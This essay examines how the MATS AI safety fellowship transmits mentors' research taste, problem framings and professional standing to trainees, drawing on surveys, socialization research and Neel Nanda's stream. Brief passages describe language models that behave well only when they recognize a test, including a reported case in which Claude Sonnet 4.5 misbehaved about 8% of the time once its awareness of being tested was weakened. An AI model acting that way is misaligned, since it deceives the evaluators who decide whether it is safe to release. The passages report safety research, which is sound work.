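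Much of this judgement is tacit knowledge, an idea the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made famous in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He observed that people know more than they can tell. Most of us, for example, can pick a friend's face out of a crowd without being able to say how. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British groups that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser. The builders did not always know which details mattered, so they could not have written them all down.

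Collins later distinguished knowledge that people could put into words but haven't from knowledge that resists being put into words. Research taste seems to include both. Nanda has written down much of his. *How I Think About My Research Process* divides a project into stages and lists common mistakes at each, and a companion post, *My research process key mindsets truth seeking*, warns that overly credulous researchers usually feel as if they are simply doing research. Anyone can read this advice, but it doesn't tell a trainee how sceptical to be about the graph she made yesterday. Her mentor can tell her that at their weekly meeting.

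To learn taste faster, Nanda also recommends that the trainee predict the mentor's answer before asking a question. If she is wrong, she finds out what the mentor noticed that she didn't, then restates the reasoning in her own words to check her understanding. He compares this to training a neural network on labelled examples, with the mentor supplying the labels.

The technique looks very effective for reproducing a mentor's judgement, including its errors, because the labels record only what the mentor thinks. As a safeguard, Nanda suggests writing down predictions about projects and checking them against what happens. This is probably a trainee's best way to resist a mentor's taste where it is wrong, but a ten-week programme ends before most predictions about the value of a research direction can be tested.

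Some trainees in winter 2023–24 had little chance to absorb their mentor's taste. One met their mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week towards the end. Another, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, relied on a research manager and a fellow trainee instead. This trainee found the arrangement great for intellectual freedom but would have liked more involvement.

### The research plan and the view of the danger

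MATS teaches problem framing more formally than it teaches taste. In winter 2023–24 it ran seven weekly discussions on questions such as how hard alignment is, what AI companies are doing and how the field should set its priorities. MATS enrolled everyone who did not opt out, but the median trainee attended only four discussions, and about 57% would have preferred fewer. MATS therefore planned to make the discussions opt-in for future cohorts.

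By contrast, every trainee had to write the mid-programme research plan. In an invented example, a trainee is studying language models that behave well only when they recognize a test. Her threat model is that a company releases a dangerous model because it passed every safety test. Her theory of change is that a method for hiding the signs of a test would let the company see how the model normally behaves and delay the release. She schedules two weeks to build a set of disguised tests, three to compare methods and two to write up the results.

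By the time the trainee writes the plan, she has been working on the project for several weeks. If her mentor proposed it, the obvious way to fill in the first two parts is to repeat the mentor's reasons. Defending them on paper may persuade her that they are right, or it may expose a gap, such as a company that would release the model anyway, and lead her to change the project. The plan can therefore pass on a mentor's framing or give the trainee her best opportunity to question it, and MATS has not reported how often either happens.

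A trainee also has to consider who will read her plan. In winter 2023–24, ten MATS alumni graded the plans, and the grades helped decide who received an extension. Many trainees reused parts of their plans in grant applications to the Long-Term Future Fund. Thomas Larsen, a former trainee whose testimonial described how MATS changed his view of the problem, was by then a grantmaker at the fund and ran a workshop for trainees on how it made decisions. A trainee with an unusual view of the danger from AI would have had to persuade people who had mostly come through the same community.

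Requiring a theory of change may favour research whose impact can be predicted. This concern came up in the comments on Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which sets out the research strategy of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind. One commenter argued that thinking in terms of theories of change steers people away from major discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both were discussing established researchers, but the first commenter's objection seems stronger for trainees, who have a few weeks to find a theory of change that a grader will accept.

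The trainees rated their improvement in constructing a theory of change at 1.25 points out of ten, slightly below their gains in taste, depth and breadth. These self-ratings are too close together for their order to mean much.

A trainee presents a talk or poster at the closing symposium and learns which parts of her argument convince people who haven't spent the past two months in her stream. Trainees who continue into the extension see their mentors less often and are expected to work more independently. In winter 2023–24, applicants for the extension needed their mentor's endorsement, and funding from outside MATS helped. MATS accepted 72% of the 50 applicants and reports a rate of roughly 80% for recent cohorts.

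In 2023, MATS responded to critics who thought programmes like it were producing overly deferential researchers. It said it advised trainees to "download but don't defer", meaning that a trainee should understand her mentor's view well enough to predict his conclusions without taking them on trust. Several trainees had switched mentors during the programme when their interests diverged.

### Peers, research managers and visiting speakers

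In the same response, MATS pointed out that trainees have far more contact with one another than with their mentors. It tried to separate members of the same stream when assigning housing and discussion groups, so a trainee in interpretability might have dinner with someone who thinks interpretability will never make AI safe. One participant in winter 2023–24 said the randomly assigned discussion groups introduced them to people they would not otherwise have met.

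But each stream usually shared an office, so a trainee worked among people who had chosen the same mentor. These peers may well strengthen the mentor's influence, because they repeat his advice to one another and a trainee can more easily drop a doubt that nobody around her shares. How much peers dilute a mentor's views depends on which peers a trainee talks to, and MATS has published nothing that would answer this question.

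Visiting speakers offered more direct disagreement. The 12 seminars in winter 2023–24 included one by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, and two by Buck Shlegeris, who looks for relatively cheap safety measures that AI companies could adopt. Anyone who took both seriously would have had to consider whether safety requires a deep theory of intelligence. Trainees said that seminars contributed only a small part of the programme's value, which is unsurprising if speakers stayed only an hour and projects were already under way.

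Research managers work for MATS, so trainees can discuss doubts about their projects with someone who has no stake in the mentor's agenda. One trainee valued having "someone I can safely talk with", and another said their manager gave them space to question what they were working on. Of the trainees who answered the final survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once.

The earlier support staff did not usually meet mentors. MATS changed this after a trial with Ethan Perez's trainees in autumn 2023, in which a staff member met each trainee every week and sent Perez a report on their progress and problems. Perez thought the reports gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins. The new arrangement helps mentors notice when a project is in trouble, but it also means that the person a trainee confides in is in regular contact with the trainee's mentor. Some trainees may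 be more guarded as a result, even though MATS said managers would share information only with the trainee's consent.

### Six socialization tactics

*Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977), a working paper published in final form in 1979, set out the standard scheme that organizational researchers use to compare how workplaces train newcomers. The scheme has six dimensions, and the definitions here are adapted from QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a short guide for employers.

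| Dimension | What it describes | At MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Whether newcomers train together or separately | Both |
| Formal or informal | Whether they train apart from experienced members or learn on the job among them | Depends on the stream |
| Sequential or random | Whether training has distinct steps | Sequential |
| Fixed or variable | Whether the steps have a timetable | Fixed, except for the extension |
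| Serial or disjunctive | Whether experienced members guide newcomers | Mostly serial |
| Investiture or divestiture | Whether the group affirms the identity newcomers bring or tries to replace it | Mostly investiture |

The first two dimensions fit MATS poorly. Trainees attend the same seminars and live together, but most of their research training takes place within a stream. MATS looks formal because it has its own offices, staff and milestones, yet trainees learn mainly by doing real research with a practitioner. The arrangement at the Alignment Research Center is close to ordinary on-the-job training, since trainees work in the organization's office and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with its other researchers or learning about their work.

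The steps and timetable at MATS are clear enough, but they don't lead to a particular position. Van Maanen and Schein had in mind organizations that prepare people for a role inside them, whereas MATS prepares most of its trainees to work elsewhere, perhaps as company researchers, founders or doctoral students. Trainees are joining a whole field, or sometimes just their mentor's part of it.

Serial socialization is the best fit and probably matters most for passing on an agenda, since the mentor often has the kind of job the trainee wants. It fails when the mentor is rarely present. MATS also leans towards investiture, because mentors choose trainees for skills they already have and MATS encourages trainees to "own" their projects. According to AcaWiki's *Doing new things in old ways*, Van Maanen later complained that socialization research concentrated on institutions that try to erase newcomers'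 differences. MATS does not try to do this, though trainees from other fields may have to unlearn some things. Nanda warns that research taste often transfers poorly between fields and can bring unhelpful habits with it.

In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those whose employers used structured tactics, such as group training with a timetable and a role model, were more satisfied and more committed, but made fewer attempts to change how their job was done. If the same holds for research, MATS's milestones and mentors should encourage trainees to continue existing agendas, while separate projects and informal learning should make departures more likely. The study can't show which effect is stronger at MATS. It also relied on self-reports from people in ordinary jobs, and changing how one does a job is a much smaller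 step than starting a research agenda.

### Nanda's stream before and after 2025

Nanda's stream is a good case for studying how mentors pass agendas and problem framings to trainees, because he has written a lot about it and has publicly changed his mind about what his field should do.

The stream still begins with an online phase much like the one in winter 2023–24, and Nanda now takes about eight people from it into the main programme. They work in pairs, and each pair meets him for an hour and a half a week while writing a paper. He says that five of his eight trainees in summer 2025 started with almost no interpretability experience, so he can't have chosen those five because they already knew the field.

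He also influences people he does not take on. In summer 2025, five participants who did not advance past the online phase found other mentors at MATS, taking at least some of his training into those streams. He also helped eight to ten participants write papers based on their short projects.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed direction in stages. A post listed on team member Kramár's profile announced in March 2025 that the team was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* followed at the end of November, and Nanda (2025) presented the new approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had stopped aiming for a complete account of how neural networks work. It would now pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests researchers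 can run on today's models.

The team's main evidence was its own experience. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal activity. In hindsight, the team thought it had learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. Tests on actual tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected detectors built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

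It contrasted this with work at Anthropic on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognizing them. When researchers weakened its internal representation of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than a simpler technique.

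Three of the four things a mentor can pass on changed substantially. The list of problems moved towards the behaviour of current models. The team now advised trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Taste also changed, and the team now gave little weight to an elegant explanation of a network's parts unless it helped with a task or produced a testable prediction. The view of the danger changed least. The team still wanted to help advanced AI go well, but had a different idea of what counted as progress.

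The new statement also excluded toy models and very small language models, including GPT-2 Small, from the settings it described as reliably useful, and called for a stronger justification for projects on them. All four papers that Nanda's trainees had read two years earlier are about such models. The trainees may have learned a great deal from those papers, but they also learned a standard for good problems that their mentor later revised.

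Applicants heard about the new approach before the wider field did. By August 2025, Nanda was telling them he was fairly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering, and he gave them a new list of problems. Trainees that summer were already studying why training a model on flawed code can make it behave badly in other ways, and how to interpret models that reason step by step. Earlier trainees had worked on sparse autoencoders and related tools, but also on practical questions, such as how to disable a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Trainees' projects therefore shifted gradually, beginning before the team published its statement.

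Trainees may also have influenced Nanda. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists two of his former trainees, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, among the statement's authors. Two of the statement's worked examples, on how models recognize familiar names and on controlling what a model learns from fine-tuning, match projects that Nanda lists among his trainees' best work. Other trainees had examined basic flaws in sparse autoencoders. So this was not simply a case of a mentor revising his views and his trainees following.

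The new approach has shaped how Nanda recruits. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a notice sent to a mailing list for mathematicians and computer scientists, announced another online phase for about 32 people in February 2026. MATS describes his approach in that summer's stream as "pragmatic". Conmy now has his own stream, which tests interpretability techniques against simpler alternatives, and he interviews people from Nanda's online phase whom Nanda can't take. Conmy helped write the statement, so his stream is evidence that the approach is spreading to new trainees, but not that he got it from Nanda.

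None of this shows that later trainees came to share the new view. They applied to a stream that advertised it, so many may have agreed with it already, and others may have just wanted to work with Nanda. Outsiders can also reject the argument, as *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* does when it objects that judging interpretability by task performance rewards whatever scores well, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The best evidence would be the research plans that Nanda's trainees wrote before and after the change, because each contains a threat model and a theory of change in the trainee's own words. MATS does not appear to have published them.

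## How programmes assign standing

Some people apply to Nanda's stream mainly because he runs it, whatever he currently thinks about interpretability. They are drawn by his standing, meaning how highly other researchers regard him. Fellowships also give people standing they did not have before. Newcomers soon learn that some programmes are harder to get into than others, that MATS rejects most of the researchers who want to mentor, and that mentors are more willing to keep and recommend some trainees.

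### Scarcity and the value of admission

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure includes everyone who filled in the first form. About 7% of those who completed every stage got in, which may be the fairer comparison with 2022. Places have become scarcer mostly because more people apply. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports 878 applicants for winter 2024–25 and 2,210 for summer 2026, an increase of about 150%, while the cohort grew by a little over half. Cost also affects how many people a programme can take. SPAR took about 300 people in one recent batch, roughly three times as many as MATS, which was easier because SPAR is remote and part-time and pays no stipend.

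When a programme has few places, admission is a credential even if the programme teaches nothing. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them would make strong researchers, but employers can't tell which. If the programme admits 330, at most 30% of its trainees can be strong, however good its judgement, whereas if it admits 43, all of them could be. Say it chooses moderately well and 20 of the 43 are strong. An employer who knows only that someone got in should then put her chance of being strong at 47%, up from 10%, even before she starts the programme. The economist Michael Spence made a related argument in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which describes how employers can reward education even when it doesn't make people more productive, because abler people find it easier to obtain.

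The effect depends on good selection. A programme that chose 43 applicants at random would be just as exclusive, but only about 10% of its trainees would be strong. Employers can easily find out that a programme is hard to enter, but they know much less about how well it selects. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants is "largely guesswork". In summer 2026 MATS had about 63 people on its waiting list, many of whom were probably hard to distinguish from those with offers. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers.

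It's also unclear whether trainees have improved as places have become scarcer. MATS staff have said that mentors' ratings rose consistently, but *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of ten for the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. The last average is the highest, but one high average doesn't establish a trend. However, mentors may judge trainees against what they have come to expect, which would hide a real improvement.

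One critic of MATS argued that a falling acceptance rate could be a bad sign, because a programme known for leading to prestigious, well-paid jobs attracts more people who mainly want those jobs. The ratings can't show whether this is happening either, since a careerist may do excellent work for ten weeks.

### What alumni say they gained

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, one of the unsigned analyses of MATS's data, covers 106 of them, all from cohorts since summer 2023. Alumni chose whether to take part, so the sample probably contains too many who did well or stayed in touch. They named these benefits:

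| Benefit | Times named |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the most common single answer in the table, with 32 mentions. The written conclusion is that alumni named skill less often than networks and credentials, presumably because the author added up the next three answers, which total 75.

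That sum is a poor basis for the conclusion. The six totals add up to 126, more than the number of respondents, so some people named more than one benefit. The 75 mentions could have come from anywhere between 30 and 75 people. The list also has three entries for networks and credentials but only one for skill. If it had listed programming, experimental design and writing separately, skill might have received more mentions than networks and credentials.

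Two of the three entries can be more than credentials. A connection may be a colleague who reads drafts, and a mentor's reference can tell an employer how someone actually worked. The third, the résumé, is the clearest case of a credential, and alumni named it almost exactly as often as skill. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, alumni also said that MATS had made them more likely to apply for jobs both by improving their skills and by giving them "legible career capital", meaning achievements an employer can easily recognize. Neither survey can establish which mattered more to employers, because alumni who got a job after MATS rarely know whether they would have got it with the same skills but without MATS on their résumés.

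The 2025 analysis also reports where alumni work, but these figures look wrong. All four respondents whose latest cohort was the spring 2024 extension are listed as working both at AI safety organizations and at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Across all cohorts, the figures imply that about 95% of respondents work at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier labs, so at least three quarters must be in both groups. The analysis may count companies' safety teams in both, but 81% would still be a surprisingly high share for frontier labs. The figures are best ignored until someone checks them against the original answers.

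### Movement between programmes

People's choice of a second fellowship is some evidence of how they rank the programmes. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined the online profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job. He found that 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did one afterwards. Since 21.5% had done at least one of these, about 13 people must have done both.

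| Programme | People in the dataset | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

People were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it, while the reverse was true of ERA. Clay infers that ERA feeds into other programmes, which surprised him because he considers it about as prestigious and competitive as most of them. MATS's position surprised him less. MATS also has a strong reputation outside the organization. The Cognitive Revolution introduced it as the largest programme of its kind and "by many accounts" the most impactful.

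The programmes seem to form two ladders, one for technical research and one for governance. Among technical programmes, the strongest links were between MATS and each of SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7). Among governance programmes, they were between GovAI, run by the Centre for the Governance of AI, and each of ERA (13), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (9) and Talos Network (7), which places people in policy work. Clay counted movement in either direction, so these totals do not prove that people always moved towards MATS or GovAI. But one person who had applied to several programmes saw those two as more senior than Pivotal, ERA and Talos.

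A second fellowship may not be a step up. A commenter on Clay's post suggested that some people need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers, while others need three. Some may also take another fellowship because they couldn't find a job. Clay's data include people who were still in a programme and so had no later activity to count, which lowers the figures in the last column, perhaps more for some programmes than for others.

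The figures come from LinkedIn, so they miss anyone who does not mention a fellowship there. Clay thinks people are much less likely to list junior programmes, so 12.4% probably underestimates how many had prior experience. If he is right, the omissions are a sign of how the programmes rank. Someone who has completed MATS may feel that a part-time introductory programme no longer adds much to her profile.

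### Trainees who become mentors

Mentoring has also become a mark of standing. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Kidd counted 115 applications to mentor for summer 2025, about a third more than for the previous winter. In a MATS survey about an earlier cohort, the benefits mentors named most often included helping newcomers, gaining mentoring experience and advancing their own projects.

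Successful trainees add to a mentor's reputation, which attracts more applicants. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* (August 2025), Nanda told applicants that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He added that seven former trainees were doing interpretability research at frontier labs and two were leading teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Applicants have good reason to care about this record, but it doesn't show how much Nanda contributed, because a famous mentor can also choose from stronger applicants.

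Some trainees later become mentors. Nina Panickssery, who trained at MATS in 2023, has since mentored for two programmes. Arthur Conmy had published several interpretability papers before he worked with Nanda at MATS. By August 2025 he was leading Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team under Nanda, and his MATS profile now lists Anthropic as his employer. For his own stream, Conmy also interviews people Nanda can't take, so someone who narrowly misses Nanda's stream may still impress Conmy, who trained in it.

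Former MATS trainees can influence a newcomer's standing at almost every stage. Teun van der Weij, who took part in the winter 2023–24 cohort, now works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. He is one of two mentors for an autumn 2026 stream on scheming. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is another former MATS trainee and mentor, and as a MATS advisor he has rated prospective mentors. Former trainees have also graded research plans and worked as research managers.

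These careers show that trainees can rise quickly, but not how often they do. MATS does not appear to have published the share of its mentors who are alumni, or the share of alumni who have tried to become mentors. In a young, fast-growing field, capable people might be supervising others within three years even without a fellowship.

### How mentors rate trainees

Competition continues after admission. Nanda warns applicants that some people find his online phase very stressful because only about one in four continues, though he says participants are generally friendly and cooperative. The funded extension at the end of MATS is much less selective. About three quarters of trainees continue, so getting an extension is weak evidence of a high rank within the cohort. An employer might even wonder why a trainee did not get one, which would be unfair to people who left early for a job.

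Mentors also rate each trainee on four qualities: skill in the research area, execution of the project, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the programme's mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* examines these ratings for the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, each with 76 to 106 trainees. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the four ratings that captures the most variation between trainees.

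If the four ratings were unrelated, no combination could capture more than about 25% of the variation. If they always rose and fell together, one combination would capture all of it. In the four cohorts it captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69%, with each quality contributing about equally. We can translate these figures into ordinary correlations by assuming that every pair of ratings has the same correlation, *r*:

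share captured = (1 + 3*r*) / 4

This gives correlations of about 0.47 to 0.59. A trainee whose mentor admires her experiments is therefore likely, but far from certain, to get a good mark for mission commitment too.

The author attributes this to a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects judgements of her separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the problem in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more closely than he found believable. A mentor who sees a trainee for an hour or two a week has plenty of chances to judge her results, but may have to guess how much she knows about the wider field.

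The same pattern would appear if good trainees really were good at everything. Someone who cares about the mission may read more and work harder, and so get better results. A capable person may also learn the field's arguments as quickly as its methods.

Scores from reviewers outside the stream give modest support to the halo reading. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that reviewers' scores for trainees' research plans correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. If some trainees were better all round, reviewers should have noticed more of the difference. But reviewers see only a document, and someone can write a poor plan and then do excellent research. The scores may also be too noisy to be useful, because they had almost no relationship with whether trainees went on to publish.

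Co-mentors could provide a much better test. Suppose two mentors rate the same trainee separately. If one mentor's rating of her technical skill predicts the other's rating of her mission commitment, she probably has some general strength that both can see. If skill and commitment ratings agree only when they come from the same mentor, a halo effect is more likely. The existing analysis can't make this comparison because it averages the ratings of trainees who had more than one evaluator.

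Mentors' impressions affect more than MATS's records, because mentors also endorse extensions and write references. A reader will usually take praise for someone's judgement, skill and motivation as three pieces of evidence. If all three come from one good impression, they are closer to a single piece.

### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for work of similar quality. He called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse saying that to everyone who has, more will be given. Sociologists often use the term more broadly for cumulative advantage, in which early recognition brings resources and attention that make later success more likely.

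The original, narrower effect could easily occur in a fellowship. When a trainee publishes with a famous mentor, his name may draw more readers to the paper, but some of them may credit him with her idea. To test this, researchers could ask readers to divide the credit for a paper between its authors, varying only how well known they say the senior author is.

To test for cumulative advantage, researchers would need to compare people of similar ability who had different luck. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt did this in 2018 for early-career grants in the Netherlands. Applicants just above the cut-off received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it, partly because those below it applied for fewer grants. But Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang found in 2019 that while some young scientists who narrowly missed a grant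 from the US National Institutes of Health left the system, those who remained later produced more influential papers than those who narrowly won one.

MATS could run a similar comparison with its waiting list. If people who narrowly missed an offer in summer 2026 had fewer papers, grants and job interviews five years later than people who narrowly received one, admission would have made a lasting difference. That would not be enough to establish a Matthew effect, because trainees also get months of supervision, computing power and time to do research. An experiment could isolate the effect of the credential by asking employers to rate applications that were identical except that half mentioned the fellowship.

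The evidence from admissions is mixed so far. Applicants with a referee in the field did better, as cumulative advantage would predict. But *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of previous involvement in AI safety made almost no difference. A random listed applicant had a higher count than a random unlisted one only 52.5% of the time (with ties split evenly), compared with 50% for guessing. The gap should be larger under a simple version of cumulative advantage, in which each earlier opportunity makes the next one easier to get. The count is crude, though, since it treats a short course and a long fellowship as equal. A fault in the application form also made the details of applicants' courses and programmes unreliable, so MATS can't easily check whether the prestigious ones helped more.

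The theory also has trouble explaining why returning applicants did better than first-time applicants, even though many of them had presumably been rejected before. Rejection evidently does not rule people out, but the comparison omits anyone it discouraged from reapplying. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* notes that the form asked only whether someone had applied before. If MATS linked each person's applications across cohorts, it could find out how many narrowly rejected applicants try again and whether they catch up with those who got in the first time.

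## How far trainees depend on their mentors

A trainee can depend on her mentor intellectually, relying on his ideas about which problems matter, what makes AI dangerous and whether a result is any good. She can also depend on him practically, for what she needs to keep working, such as a project, a publication, a reference, an extension or a job. A mentor who endorses extensions and writes references therefore has power over a trainee even if she rejects all his opinions.

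A trainee may depend on her mentor for her views about AI risk, for her career prospects, or for both. An engineer with a job to return to may come to believe everything her mentor says about AI risk. A newcomer may privately think her mentor's agenda is hopeless but keep quiet because nobody else in the field can vouch for her. Public debate about MATS has mostly been about trainees adopting their mentors' views.

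### The 2023 debate about deference

In 2023, MATS responded to critics who thought that programmes like it were expanding the field too quickly and bringing in too many people with naive or overly deferential views. MATS called this a real concern and accepted that trainees might "defer to their mentors and fail to critically analyze important assumptions". A trainee who trusts a mentor's conclusions without checking the reasons will also build on any weak assumptions behind them.

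MATS advises trainees to "download but don't defer." Suppose a mentor believes that interpretability will let companies catch deceptive AI systems. A trainee has downloaded his view if she can explain each step of his argument and predict what he would say about a new result. She may then decide that one step fails. A trainee who has merely deferred accepts the same conclusion but couldn't say which steps it depends on.

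A commenter replied that MATS had combined two conflicting complaints. The commenter argued that naive views spread partly because newcomers learn research from other newcomers, which reflects too little deference. On this view, if the field is making progress, it should contain more and more people worth learning from, and newcomers should at first trust them by default. The commenter wanted more mentors who were willing to teach and didn't regard deference as a fault.

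This objection also counts against MATS's reliance on discussion among trainees, because the commenter thought learning from inexperienced peers was part of the problem.

Ryan Kidd described two ways a field can fail. In the first, nobody learns from experts and the field fills with naive, overconfident opinions. Newcomers explore widely but repeat basic mistakes, so they may not even be very original. MATS tries to prevent this by selecting people who can absorb a mentor's view, and it had generally not accepted trainees without a mentor. In the second, everyone absorbs the experts' views and then defers to them, which leads to "paradigm-locked, non-critical takes". MATS tries to prevent this by having trainees examine their assumptions and debate with peers.

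Kidd and the commenter both want newcomers to start by learning from experts. The commenter is probably right about technique, since someone who has run hundreds of experiments usually knows better than a beginner how to run the next one. The argument is weaker for questions such as whether interpretability will ever make AI safe, because experienced researchers disagree and have had little chance to find out who is right. A trainee who defers on those questions adopts the opinion of whichever mentor accepted her. If 100 trainees do this, the number who hold each opinion will depend on how many places MATS gave the mentors who hold it, and a popular opinion will be no more likely to be true than an unpopular one.

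Neither side had data on how much trainees defer. MATS's retrospective on its spring 2024 extension provides a little evidence, since 16 trainees described their career plans in it. Most were unsure what direction to take, and their doubts included which research agendas were most promising. Trainees who had simply adopted their mentors' ranking of agendas would presumably have been surer.

### What MATS's remedies do about practical dependence

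MATS's remedies for deference include encouraging trainees to own their projects, letting them switch mentors and having them debate with peers. All three could reduce intellectual dependence, but their effect on practical dependence is more mixed.

Owning a project only partly reduces a trainee's dependence, because the mentor still has to agree to it. One biosecurity mentor for MATS's autumn 2026 cohort offers "wide latitude", including for ideas the mentor has not yet considered, but keeps the right to approve the choice. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for winter 2026, applicants could submit their own research proposals instead of applying under a mentor, but this route was likely to be more selective. The winter 2027 version doesn't mention this option.

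Finding an original project also takes time. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, Boyd Kane (2026) describes a stream that spent about five of its twelve weeks on small experiments before choosing projects. He believes most streams take no more than two weeks. A trainee who spends longer looking for her own idea has less time to get a result, which she may need to impress her mentor and future employers.

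The most direct way to help trainees is to let them switch mentors. But if a trainee switches halfway through a ten-week programme, her new mentor has only about five weeks to judge whether she deserves an extension, and her former mentor still knows her work best. MATS does not appear to have reported how trainees who switched fared afterwards.

Peers can give a trainee help that she would otherwise need from her mentor, though peer debate doesn't change who endorses or recommends her. Kane says that conversations with other trainees saved him from two projects that other people were already pursuing. Those projects weren't secret, but he couldn't have found out about them online.

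MATS reduces practical dependence on mentors most by paying trainees directly. In many sciences, a doctoral student's salary and equipment come from her supervisor's grants, so a quarrel with him can threaten both. At MATS, the programme covers living costs and computing, so trainees depend on their mentors for money only indirectly. Kane had assumed he could have paid for his own experiments out of his salary, but now thinks serious work requires funding. His cohort's standard computing budget was $1,000 a week for each trainee, and he and a teammate asked for $3,000 more. He reports that a few people training models by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error, spent $40,000 or more in three months.

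### Who decides on an extension

In 2023 MATS justified its extension by saying that two months is sometimes too short to recognize a promising researcher, which makes the extension sound partly like a longer trial. The rules have changed since then, but mentors have kept their influence.

| | Spring 2024 | Rules for winter 2026 | Rules for winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 4–6 months | 6 or 12 months |
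| Mentor's endorsement | Required | Requested, and usually followed | Required |
| Funding | Trainee finds it | Trainee finds it, with help from MATS | MATS arranges it |
| Other grounds | Graded research plan | Approval by MATS's executive team | Strong project and "supplementary information" |

For winter 2026, MATS said that its executive team would ask for the mentor's endorsement, that funders probably would too, and that they "usually defer to their judgment". This is sensible because the mentor has seen the most of the trainee's work, but it means that a grant from an outside funder may largely repeat the mentor's opinion rather than add a second one.

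According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions* for winter 2027, MATS now arranges funding for extensions itself. This is probably a considerable relief to trainees, who used to apply for grants in the middle of the programme. In winter 2023–24, MATS found that trainees saw funding as a bigger obstacle to their careers at the end of the programme than at the start, even though most other obstacles had shrunk. Outside funders no longer assess trainees for extensions, but little is lost, because a trainee with a grant but no endorsement from her mentor would probably not have got an extension anyway. A trainee also needs her mentor's endorsement to work remotely during her extension.

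MATS accepts most people who apply for an extension, so mentors seem to block few applicants. But the acceptance rate leaves out trainees who didn't apply because they knew their mentor wouldn't support them.

### When a mentor is absent or leaves

Alumni of the spring 2024 extension advised their successors to plan for "potential mentor absence" and to agree in advance how much support to expect. About 45% of that cohort worked remotely, and some people missed the collaborative energy of the main programme. MATS found that research managers were more useful during the extension than before it, largely because mentors were less involved.

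A trainee with an absent mentor has to make her own decisions, and may become a more independent and better researcher as a result. But she also needs a recommendation from that mentor, who will know less about her work, and a vague reference won't help her much.

MATS's published guidance for trainees has no rule for a mentor who withdraws altogether, and MATS does not appear to have reported how often this happens. A second mentor is the obvious protection, and trainees with only one busy mentor are more exposed. In the autumn 2026 cohort, some co-mentors in the Anthropic stream are as involved as the primary mentor, and some trainees at the Alignment Research Center work with several mentors. One biosecurity mentor expects trainees to also get roughly weekly help from another member of his research group.

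A mentor's move to another employer is less of a problem if he keeps supervising the trainee, because he already knows her. MATS would still pay for her housing and computing, but she could lose access to unpublished models or tools at his old company. His new employer also might not let him continue supervising her. Having co-mentors at different organizations reduces this risk. Kane's mentors were Alex Turner at Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud at Anthropic, so a policy change at one company would not necessarily have left Kane without supervision.

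### Research managers and the separation of support from evaluation

When a trainee's project is going badly, she may not want to tell the mentor who will decide whether to recommend her. This was one reason MATS had a separate support team. In its 2023 discussion of deference, MATS called this separation of support from evaluation "air-gapping." MATS also pointed out that the team let mentors spend their limited time on technical questions.

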